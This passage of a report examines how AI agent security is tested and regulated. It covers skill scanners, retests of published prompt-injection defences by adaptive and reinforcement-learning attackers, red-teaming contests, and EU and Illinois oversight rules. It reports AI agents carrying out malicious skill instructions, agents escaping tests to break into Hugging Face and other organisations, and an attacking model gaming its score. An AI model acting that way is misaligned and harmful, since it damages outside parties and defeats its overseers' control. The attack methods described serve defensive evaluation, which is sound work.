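When the sandbox missed a real malicious skill, it was usually because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out. In other cases the skill needed a live server or an account that the sandbox lacked, and a few runs exceeded the 15-minute time limit. Ji and colleagues call the agent's failure to follow an instruction a limit of coverage, not of detection. That is true of their software, but a missed skill can still harm a user whose own agent follows the instruction.

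*AgentTrap* gives a better idea of how large this problem can be. After scanning the skills, Zhuang and colleagues ran all 91 malicious tasks with several models. They tested every model with a minimal set of tools and most models inside a complete agent product as well. With minimal tools, GPT-5.4-mini carried out 43 of the attacks. In the other 48 runs, the attack never started or left no evidence. The same model had flagged 80 of the 91 tasks when it only read the files.

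The choice of agent greatly changed the result. With minimal tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out or openly refused 47 of the 91 attacks, and the remaining runs showed nothing clear. Inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same model carried out 33 and refused 56, so 89 attacks were visible. An evaluator who tested the skills only with minimal tools would have cleared dozens that the model carried out or refused in the product people use.

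Zhuang and colleagues designed these runs to test agents, not to detect malicious skills, and they specified in advance what a successful attack would look like. Someone examining an unknown skill has no such description and would probably notice fewer attacks. The results also come from one framework at a time, and the team distrusted its runs with another product, OpenClaw, because the models worked unreliably in it.

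Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they ran malicious skills in a sandbox that held fake passwords. A password leaked in one of 150 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 12 of 236 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of these skills were not designed to steal passwords, but a tester who relied on seeing a theft would still have passed nearly all of them.

The agents' comments were more informative than the thefts. On seven types of attack that both models faced, Claude mentioned the danger in 69% of runs, and the static scanner caught 68% of the skills. But they did well on different skills. The scanner caught 83% of plainly dangerous commands, while Claude remarked on them only 32% of the time. When attacks ran a ready-made program, the scanner caught 42% and Claude noticed 84%. Chen and colleagues identified these remarks partly by searching for words such as "malicious", so the figures for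 Claude are rough.

A clean run is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe, for the same reason that a failed attack is weak evidence that a product is secure. Truong-Le and colleagues say that a single run in their own sandbox may not reach the harmful step.

### Researchers who grade their own tools

Every team here that built a detector also ran the test in which that detector won or did well. Researchers naturally compare a new method with older ones, so this isn't a sign of dishonesty. But they choose the samples, the settings and the competitors, and a tool's score usually drops when somebody else tests it. SkillScan, built by Liu and colleagues, found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills in their own study. In *AgentTrap* it scored 55%, the best result among the outside scanners. A buyer who had read only the original study would have expected a much higher score, though the two tests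 aren't equivalent, because Liu and colleagues were also looking for careless programming.

Cisco's scanner is a useful check, because three of the teams tested it and none of them made it:

| Test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues, mostly constructed skills | 29% | 10% |
| Ji and colleagues, constructed skills | 64% | 2% |
| Ji and colleagues, real skills | 99% | not tested |
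| Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% |

The teams' different settings explain part of the spread. Zhuang and colleagues, for instance, tested only the scanner's fixed rules. The choice of skills must explain much of the rest, since Ji and colleagues got both 64% and 99% from the same scanner. A single detection rate for such a tool therefore depends mostly on the collection of skills used to test it.

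The real malicious skills available for testing are surprisingly alike, which makes them a less trustworthy test than they sound. The 622 that Ji and colleagues used came from a set of 703 that Guo and colleagues had gathered. About 86% of that set used the same trick, and 81% came from two accounts. A scanner that recognises this one campaign will score very well. VirusTotal flagged nothing in *AgentTrap*, but when Guo and colleagues scored it on the real skills alone, it rose from near the bottom of their ranking of 12 tools to the top, a difference of 66 percentage points in the share it caught.

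Constructed skills are more varied but can favour one method over the other. Guo and colleagues generated over 3,000 malicious skills and kept only those whose harmful behaviour they had observed in a sandbox. This is a sensible way to confirm that the skills are malicious, but it excludes skills that tend to lie dormant in a sandbox, which gives an advantage to detectors that work by running skills. Ji and colleagues made a similar selection among the real skills, leaving out 81 of the 703 because their sandbox could not reproduce the harmful effect. Counting all 81 as misses would lower the sandbox's detection rate on undisguised real skills from 88% to about 78%.

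Several teams found, using different samples, that reading the files and running them catch different skills. That broad result still stands, but this means the exact percentages will not apply to another marketplace.

### When most alarms are false

In these tests, at least half the skills were often malicious. In a marketplace nearly all of them are harmless, so most alarms can be false, as they were for Perplexity's classifier of web pages. Suppose that 1% of skills are malicious, and that a detector catches 97% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, as the sandbox did on the benchmark. Among 10,000 skills, 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 97. Of the 9,900 harmless skills it flags 198. The share of alarms that are correct is then

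97 / (97 + 198) = 0.33

or about one in three.

The 1% assumption is reasonable. Guo and colleagues cite a count by the security company Snyk, which confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on one marketplace, or 1.9%. At that rate, about half the alarms would be correct. Liu and colleagues' figure of 26.1% is unsuitable here because it counts every skill with at least one vulnerability, including those by honest developers who were careless or asked for more access than they needed.

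The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. The 2% figure comes from three false alarms in 150 tests, which covered only 50 different skills in three versions each, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from under 0.5% to nearly 6%. If 1% of skills were malicious, between 70% and 15% of alarms would then be correct. Truong-Le and colleagues report less encouraging figures. Their combined system wrongly flagged 5 of 60 harmless skills, so about one in eleven of its alarms would be correct. Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged 33 of the 60, so only about one in sixty of its alarms would be correct.

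A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the example, a person has to examine 295 skills instead of 10,000, and only 3 of the 9,705 unflagged skills are malicious. The chance that an unflagged skill is malicious is therefore about 1 in 3,200, compared with 1 in 100 before screening. It would be about 1 in 750 at the sandbox's 87% detection rate for real skills. A marketplace could reasonably hold back flagged skills until a person has reviewed them, but it would be wrong to ban their developers automatically.

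Checking the alarms takes more effort than running the scans. Guo and colleagues mention that major platforms receive over 500 new skills a day. One sandbox, at 153 seconds per skill, could run 500 in about 21 hours, and a scanner as fast as that of Chen and colleagues would need four seconds. If 1% of the 500 were malicious, the sandbox would raise about 15 alarms a day, 10 of them false, and someone who can read both code and instructions would have to check each one.

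### From skill files to prose documents

These experiments can't show what percentage of an AI product's weaknesses document review misses, because the scanners read the code that would run. A person who reviews a system card or a security policy has less information than any of the scanners, and is more like the model that chooses an MCP tool by its description.

The share of inconsistent tool descriptions, about 11%, doesn't carry over to companies' security documents either. Tool descriptions are often a sentence or two written by a volunteer, and many were generated automatically from comments in the code. A company's security documents are longer, more people check them, and customers may sue over false statements. But they also cover far more, and the company has more reason to make its product look good. The study does show that descriptions drift from the code without any intent to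 deceive, and that a reader can't detect most of the mismatches from the description alone. The one exception is a vague description, which a reader can see is vague.

Unlike the scanners, human reviewers can ask what a sentence means, request a missing file and compare several documents, as METR did with Anthropic. They also seldom face an author who has tuned the text to exploit the way they read. The scanner's fall from 99% to 10% is therefore a reason to worry about hostile suppliers, but it is little evidence about how review would work for an honest company with an out-of-date manual.

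The wording of the question may affect people as well. When Shi and colleagues asked a model to confirm consistency, it overlooked half the problems, and a reviewer with a checklist of controls to confirm is doing much the same task. These studies don't show whether people make the same mistake, because they treated people's judgments as the correct answers. Two members of Shi and colleagues' team labelled each of the 400 sampled tools, and a third settled disagreements. To compare people fairly, somebody would have to plant known weaknesses in a working product, give its documents to one team and the product to another, and allow both the same number of hours.

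## Published defences retested by stronger attackers

A buyer who can't attack an AI product has to rely on someone else's tests, which are often reported as a single number, the attack success rate. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind retested twelve published safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

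### The twelve defences and the new attacks

Researchers call safeguards of this kind defences. Three of the twelve add wording to the model's prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not overlook it. Three others train the model on examples of attacks, and four are detectors that scan text for attacks.

The remaining two defences detect instructions planted in a text by checking whether the model follows them. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON, which its developers called "provable" in their paper's title, runs the agent a second time on the same text with a different, harmless request. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the text probably prompted them,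 not the user.

Nasr and colleagues used known kinds of attack. In all their methods, the attacker proposes a text, tries it on the protected system, scores the result and uses the score to write a better text. In the automated search, a language model wrote the texts and had up to 800 tries per scenario. The team also trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and gave that model the methods section of the paper describing each defence. They used gradients against one defence. They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

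The team tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent handles e-mail, travel bookings and chat messages, some of which contain hidden instructions. AgentDojo includes a standard attack text, so the results compare that attack with newer ones on the same system. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, while the other rows use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Standard attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
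|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a success rate of 2% on the same benchmark. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a defence.

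The team used different tests for the other four defences, and the trained attacker did even better. It succeeded every time against StruQ, Data Sentinel and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

Some of the paper's summary statements are stronger than its detailed results. The main text gives attack success rates above 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, the search succeeded only 47% and 69% of the time. Its success rate against GPT-5 Mini did not exceed 81% with any defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would close the gap, but they did not test this.

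They also write that human contestants beat every challenge, but an appendix lists a 0.0% success rate for two settings of GPT-5 behind the Protect AI detector. Rounding may explain the zeros, and so may the contest's stricter rule that the agent had to finish both the user's task and the attacker's.

The comparison between people and programs also needs care. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, people succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. But a scenario counted as a human success if any contestant broke it, and hundreds may have tried, whereas the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

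### Why the fixed tests misled

The GPT-5 Mini results are the clearest evidence against fixed tests. With no defence, the model resisted AgentDojo's standard attack every time, yet the search found a working attack in 75% of scenarios. Anyone could therefore have put a useless filter in front of this model and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero on the standard attack. All seven add-on defences in the table did score zero on that attack with GPT-5 Mini.

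A fixed set consists of attacks that worked on some earlier model. Developers often use the same sort of examples to build a defence, so a good score may show only that the defence recognises those examples. Some developers had also run automated attacks, but these were generic and not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers had already learned this lesson with image classifiers, where variants of known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

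CAISI had measured the same effect in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The best existing attack in AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, which worked 81% of the time on tasks the team had not used while writing them. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces. Both tests used the same model, and only the attack changed. That model is long out of date, so the 81% can't be used to judge today's products.

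The twelve retested defences all depend on how a language model, large or small, responds to hostile text. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, where untrusted text can't change the agent's plan, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. The retest therefore does not show that every protection fails.

### Public competitions

A contest can bring in more attackers than a company could employ. The security company Gray Swan and UK AISI held one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 kinds of harmful behaviour from 22 models, and 62,000 successes. It reported that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 1.47% to 6.49%. In an example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a user gets an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records.

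Gray Swan's next contest covered only indirect prompt injection, and a successful attack also had to stay hidden from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. These figures can't show whether models had improved since the first contest, because the models, the tasks and the definition of success had all changed.

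The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is the share of attempts that succeeded, but contestants found at least one working attack on it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The 0.5% figure should give little reassurance to a company whose product resembles one of those 13 scenarios, because an attacker needs only one text that works and can then reuse it. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

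The organisers describe their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and real attackers seldom have either advantage. But "upper bound" is too strong, because the rates average over all contestants, including beginners. A few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and their success rates alone would presumably have been much higher.

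### Where current models stand

The contests are now held repeatedly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds through August 2026 and a three-week bug bounty for attacks on complete agent products. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such contests as particularly useful for models that already withstand known attacks.

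On Gray Swan's benchmark, the best models now do very well. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, passes on these figures:

| Model | Attack succeeds on one attempt | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

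A test published in November 2026 gives reason to doubt that anyone has solved prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios and attacked several models, including the company's newest, Gemini 4 Argon. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 tries per scenario. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, it succeeded in at most 1% of scenarios within 150 tries. When Argon itself ran it, the attack succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within the full 320. The attack succeeded in 95% to 99% of scenarios within 150 tries against Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download.

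The 34% probably overstates the danger to a user of a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models, and they chose harmless goals, such as making an agent that was booking a tutor also record someone's blood pressure. The figure therefore does not reflect whether a model would have refused a harmful goal, such as stealing a password. The researchers argue, however, that an attacker can sometimes combine innocent-looking steps into something harmful, such as ransomware. They did not test any Claude or GPT models, so the results do not show how Opus 5 would perform.

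### What a failed attack proves

Suppose that each attack attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and that attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. After n failures, the largest p that is still reasonably believable is the one that would produce so many failures 5% of the time, and this is about 3/n. Statisticians call it the 95% upper bound. For 300 failures it is 1%:

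(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

So a tester who fails 300 times in a row has not ruled out that one attempt in a hundred works. The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has this chance:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.63

If 300 attacks fail, an attacker could still have a 63% chance of getting in within 100 tries. To bring the upper bound on the success rate per try down to one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 failures.

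For Opus 5's browser test, 3/129 is about 2.3%, or one scenario in 43. Even if the 129 scenarios had been a random sample of what the browser will encounter, the result could not rule out attacks working at about that rate. People designed the scenarios, so they weren't a random sample.

### Why attempts are not independent

Measured results are sometimes higher and sometimes lower than these formulas predict. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of single attempts. At that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%.

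The formula overshoots because 4.7% is an average. Some combinations of attack and task hardly ever work and others work often, so repeated tries soon succeed on the easy ones and add little on the rest. CAISI saw the same pattern in 2025. On five malicious tasks, its attacks succeeded 57% of the time on the first try and 80% after 25 tries. If every try at every task had a 57% chance of success, 25 tries would have succeeded almost every time.

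An adaptive attacker creates the opposite error, which matters more for security, because it learns from its failures and successes. Kurakin and colleagues measured this on an older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. After 150 tries, 35% of the scenarios were still unbroken when the attacking agents started each one without stored strategies, but only 5% were when the agents could carry successful strategies from one scenario to the next.

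An attack can also improve suddenly. The model that Nasr and colleagues trained against Data Sentinel scored badly at first, because the defence caught its simple attempts at once. Midway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that worked fully. Someone who stopped the test early and applied the 3/n rule would have reported a low upper bound on the attack's success rate shortly before the defence failed. That bound applies only to the method that had failed so far, and there is no formula for the chance that someone will think of a better one.

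### The defenders' replies

Most developers of these protections don't claim they are perfect. Google DeepMind (2025) said that no model is completely immune and that the company aims to make attacks much harder and costlier. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate, measured against an adaptive attacker, as a meaningful risk. Defenders can still argue that these tests exaggerate the danger, because few real attackers are as strong as the testers, companies ban the accounts of attackers they catch, and costlier attacks attract fewer people.

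There is some evidence that strong attackers are rare. When Kurakin and colleagues had open-weight models attack Gemini 4 Argon, the best one succeeded in only about 3% of scenarios within 150 tries. But cheaper models will probably catch up with Argon's skill as an attacker.

Account bans work better against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has to use an account, which the developer can ban. OpenAI relied partly on such bans to protect ChatGPT Agent. A prompt injection reaches the model through the victim's account, so there is no attacker's account to close. The developer may still catch attackers while they practise their injections, unless they practise on another model.

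Gray Swan's prompt injection contest suggests that attackers can't easily prepare for a robust model by practising on a weaker one. None of the attacks that succeeded on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. An attacker who wants to break a robust model may therefore have to practise on that model or one about as robust, where the developer might notice. This seems to me the best argument for the defenders, though it rests on one contest and on models that companies have since replaced.

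Judging whether a defence makes attacks hard enough depends partly on measuring the effort they take. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, but they also recorded the effort needed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and no defence, the search typically needed 13 tries to find a working attack. With the seven add-on defences, it needed between 14 and 46, not counting the scenarios where it never succeeded, a difference an attacker would hardly notice. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 tries by a far stronger attacker in 87% of scenarios, which is a real increase in the effort required. That may be enough to protect an ordinary person's calendar, but not a company's payment system, where the money from one successful attack could pay for thousands of failed ones.

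### How to read a reported success rate

The same researchers can get very different results when testing the same model. Kurakin and colleagues twice used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash. With Google's outer filters off and 150 tries, the attacks succeeded in 89% of the researchers' own scenarios. With the filters on and 25 tries, they succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, or 7.5%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one could badly misjudge the model. Four details of a test matter most when interpreting its result.

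The report should state what the attackers knew. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when it had the paper and the code. Access to the model's reasoning also helps attackers. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted attack in every scenario when its reasoning was hidden, and in 92% of scenarios when the attacker could read it. A low success rate for attackers who knew nothing about the defence is weak evidence that the defence works, because real attackers can often find a published description.

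Reports should also state the attack budget behind each success rate, meaning the number of tries in each scenario and, for human testers, their time and skill. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, when the model was working through a graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A report that gave only the first figure would be accurate but would mislead anyone whose attackers can try again. Readers should also check whether a rate is a share of attempts or of scenarios. In Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts but in 35% of scenarios.

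A reader can judge whether the attacks were adaptive by checking whether the testers designed them for this defence, saw the results and revised them. If the report names only a public benchmark, they probably didn't. A reader can also check who or what decided that an attack had succeeded. One of the attacking programs trained by Nasr and colleagues learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, without achieving anything useful, so the team checked its successes by hand. CAISI had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them.

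The version tested should match the version in use, including its filters and the kind of work it does. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. In a coding environment, its successor, Opus 4.8, let through 7.03% of single attempts by an adaptive attacker, or 2.09% with safeguards on, according to VentureBeat. The newer model may be weaker or the attacker may have been stronger, and it is impossible to tell which from these results. Either way, a customer who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 could not have relied on the earlier result.

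## The EU AI Act and Illinois's audit law: what evidence the rules require

An AI company can refuse a customer who asks for better evidence than a published attack success rate, but some regulators can require it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and a new Illinois law both require developers of the most capable models to produce evidence about them, starting with documents. The EU's regulator can also test the model itself. In Illinois, an outside auditor must check each developer every year but may never have to test the model.

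### Developers must attack their own models

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and another for AI systems used for specific sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applications. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among these risks, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

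Article 55 requires the developers of such models to evaluate them, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, the Act's term for attack testing. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The regulator therefore starts with a document about a test that the developer arranged. Article 55 also says that evaluations should follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but it may be hard for a test to be both standardised and state of the art. A patient attacker can still break a model that gets a perfect score on a recognised test, as happened with GPT-5 Mini in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. A strict regulator could object that a fixed test no longer reflects the state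 of the art.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed it, but Meta has not.

### When the Commission can test a model

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require developers to provide the documents they must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. Each request must give a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These fines should make a reply better evidence than the same claim in a system card, because they give the company a reason to check its answer. A company's first answer can be wrong, as when Anthropic had to correct what it told METR about training.

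*Article 92*, on the European Commission's website, allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model on either of two grounds. The first is to judge whether a developer complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, especially after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission will therefore normally review documents before it tests a model, but it may test without doing so if it suspects a systemic risk. In either case, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

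Article 92 itself is brief about access. It mentions APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another), source code and "further appropriate technical means". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted in July, is much more specific. The Commission may ask for:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
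- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- any level of access that the developer's own employees have

The developer may not impose limits that seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Without those logs, a developer will find it harder to train a model to pass the evaluators' tests. As written, these powers go beyond the access that OpenAI reported giving UK AISI.

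The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but may be awkward to apply, because many of the people with the most experience attacking these models gained it by working with the developers.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, OpenAI revealed that agents it was testing had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then revealed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests.

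The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August, and because Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in their dealings with the AI Office.

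The Commission sent two sets of requests. The first covered security, independent outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. The second was about copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 instead reported that more than 30 companies had answered questions about safety and security, which makes the security inquiry look broader than it probably was. The Commission didn't name the companies.

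The Commission's public statements then became sharper. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The trade publication etailment, relaying a report by Heise, added that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on developers' statements (*EU-Kommission*, 2026).

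In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had answered the first requests and the AI Office was still analysing the replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that on 6 November the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, cites a report that the Commission also asked how the two companies had since changed their security practices, and about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

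None of the steps reported by the end of November was an evaluation under Article 92. The EU has tested at least one leading model, Anthropic's Mythos, but American export control orders delayed the test by months. The AFP report of this test, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* in The New Indian Express, doesn't say which power the EU used. An unnamed EU official admitted such a delay could happen again. Even a legal right to a model's weights may be slow to enforce when the developer's government controls their export.

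Whether the Act covers the incidents is also disputed, because they happened during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and three other lawmakers argue that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Regnier says the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. If Benifei is right, the Commission could demand documents about a finished model but might have little power over the testing period, when that model did the most damage.

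### High-risk systems: mostly self-assessment

The Act's second set of rules covers "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics or law enforcement (listed in Annex III). Others are part of products that safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts (Annex I).

Most systems on the first list go through internal control, the procedure in Annex VI. The company checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented, all without an outside assessor. Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants, and an applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the agent to rank it first. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist such attempts by outsiders to alter their output, but the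 company decides whether its agent resists them well enough.

Annex VII brings in a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. Among the systems on the first list, only biometric ones may need it, mainly when the company has not fully applied the EU's official technical standards. Products on the second list keep the procedures of their own safety laws, which often involve a notified body too. The version of Annex VII that the EU adopted in 2024 sets a condition for each kind of evidence:

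| What the notified body can use | When |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Always |
| Data for training and testing the system | Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires |
| Further evidence or further tests by the company | When it needs them for a proper assessment |
| Tests that it runs itself | When the company's tests do not satisfy it |
| The trained model, including its parameters | On a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient |

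A notified body must run its own tests if it finds the company's inadequate. This is a firmer duty than any in Article 92, under which the AI Office "may" evaluate. But a notified body can examine the model's internals only as a last resort, whereas the Commission can ask for the weights of a general-purpose model as soon as it begins an evaluation. A notified body can also follow the procedure by accepting the company's test report without attacking the system itself. Independent testing therefore depends largely on whether the body's staff know enough about attack testing to find a fixed set of old prompts inadequate.

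None of this applies yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the first list and 2 August 2028 for the products on the second. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again. A system on the market before its date is generally exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside an agent would count as a significant design change, though it can change how the agent responds to attacks more than any rewriting of the software around it.

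### Illinois: an audit of promises

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places its heaviest duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year, and must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

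The law firm Cooley welcomes Illinois's audit requirement as a shift from transparency to verification. Its *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the requirement with laws that rely on developers' own documents. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the audit requirement goes further than the otherwise very similar laws in California and New York.

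The Illinois law requires an audit of the company's compliance with the section that contains the framework and its related duties. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority. The clause does not require the auditor to test a model, and its access rules are suited to document review. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may forbid copying or require the auditor to read on its premises.

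The audit could still cover attack testing indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. If a company promises that outsiders will attack every model before release, the auditor has to find out whether they did. But the company writes its own framework, and a vague one gives the auditor little to check. A company that promises twelve outside tests a year but completes ten has deviated from its framework, which it could have avoided by promising only one, so the law gives companies some reason to promise less.

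The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. One auditor could argue that checking a claim about a safeguard requires attacking the safeguard. Another could argue that reading the company's test results is enough, because the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but testers of AI models have had far less time than accountants to develop these.

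Even a thorough audit would provide little evidence about ordinary security, because the only cybersecurity topic the framework has to cover is the protection of unreleased model weights. The theft of a user's e-mail through a browser agent, which Trail of Bits demonstrated with Comet, falls far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

The Illinois law partly protects the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, as in financial auditing. The company must publish the report and may redact it on limited grounds, including trade secrets and public safety. It has to describe and justify each redaction, but nobody has to state whether the missing text affects the conclusions. METR did so voluntarily for Anthropic's reports. State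 officials who ask for the report can expect only a redacted copy, although another clause allows for the possibility that they hold a full one.

### A standard that still needs a method of checking

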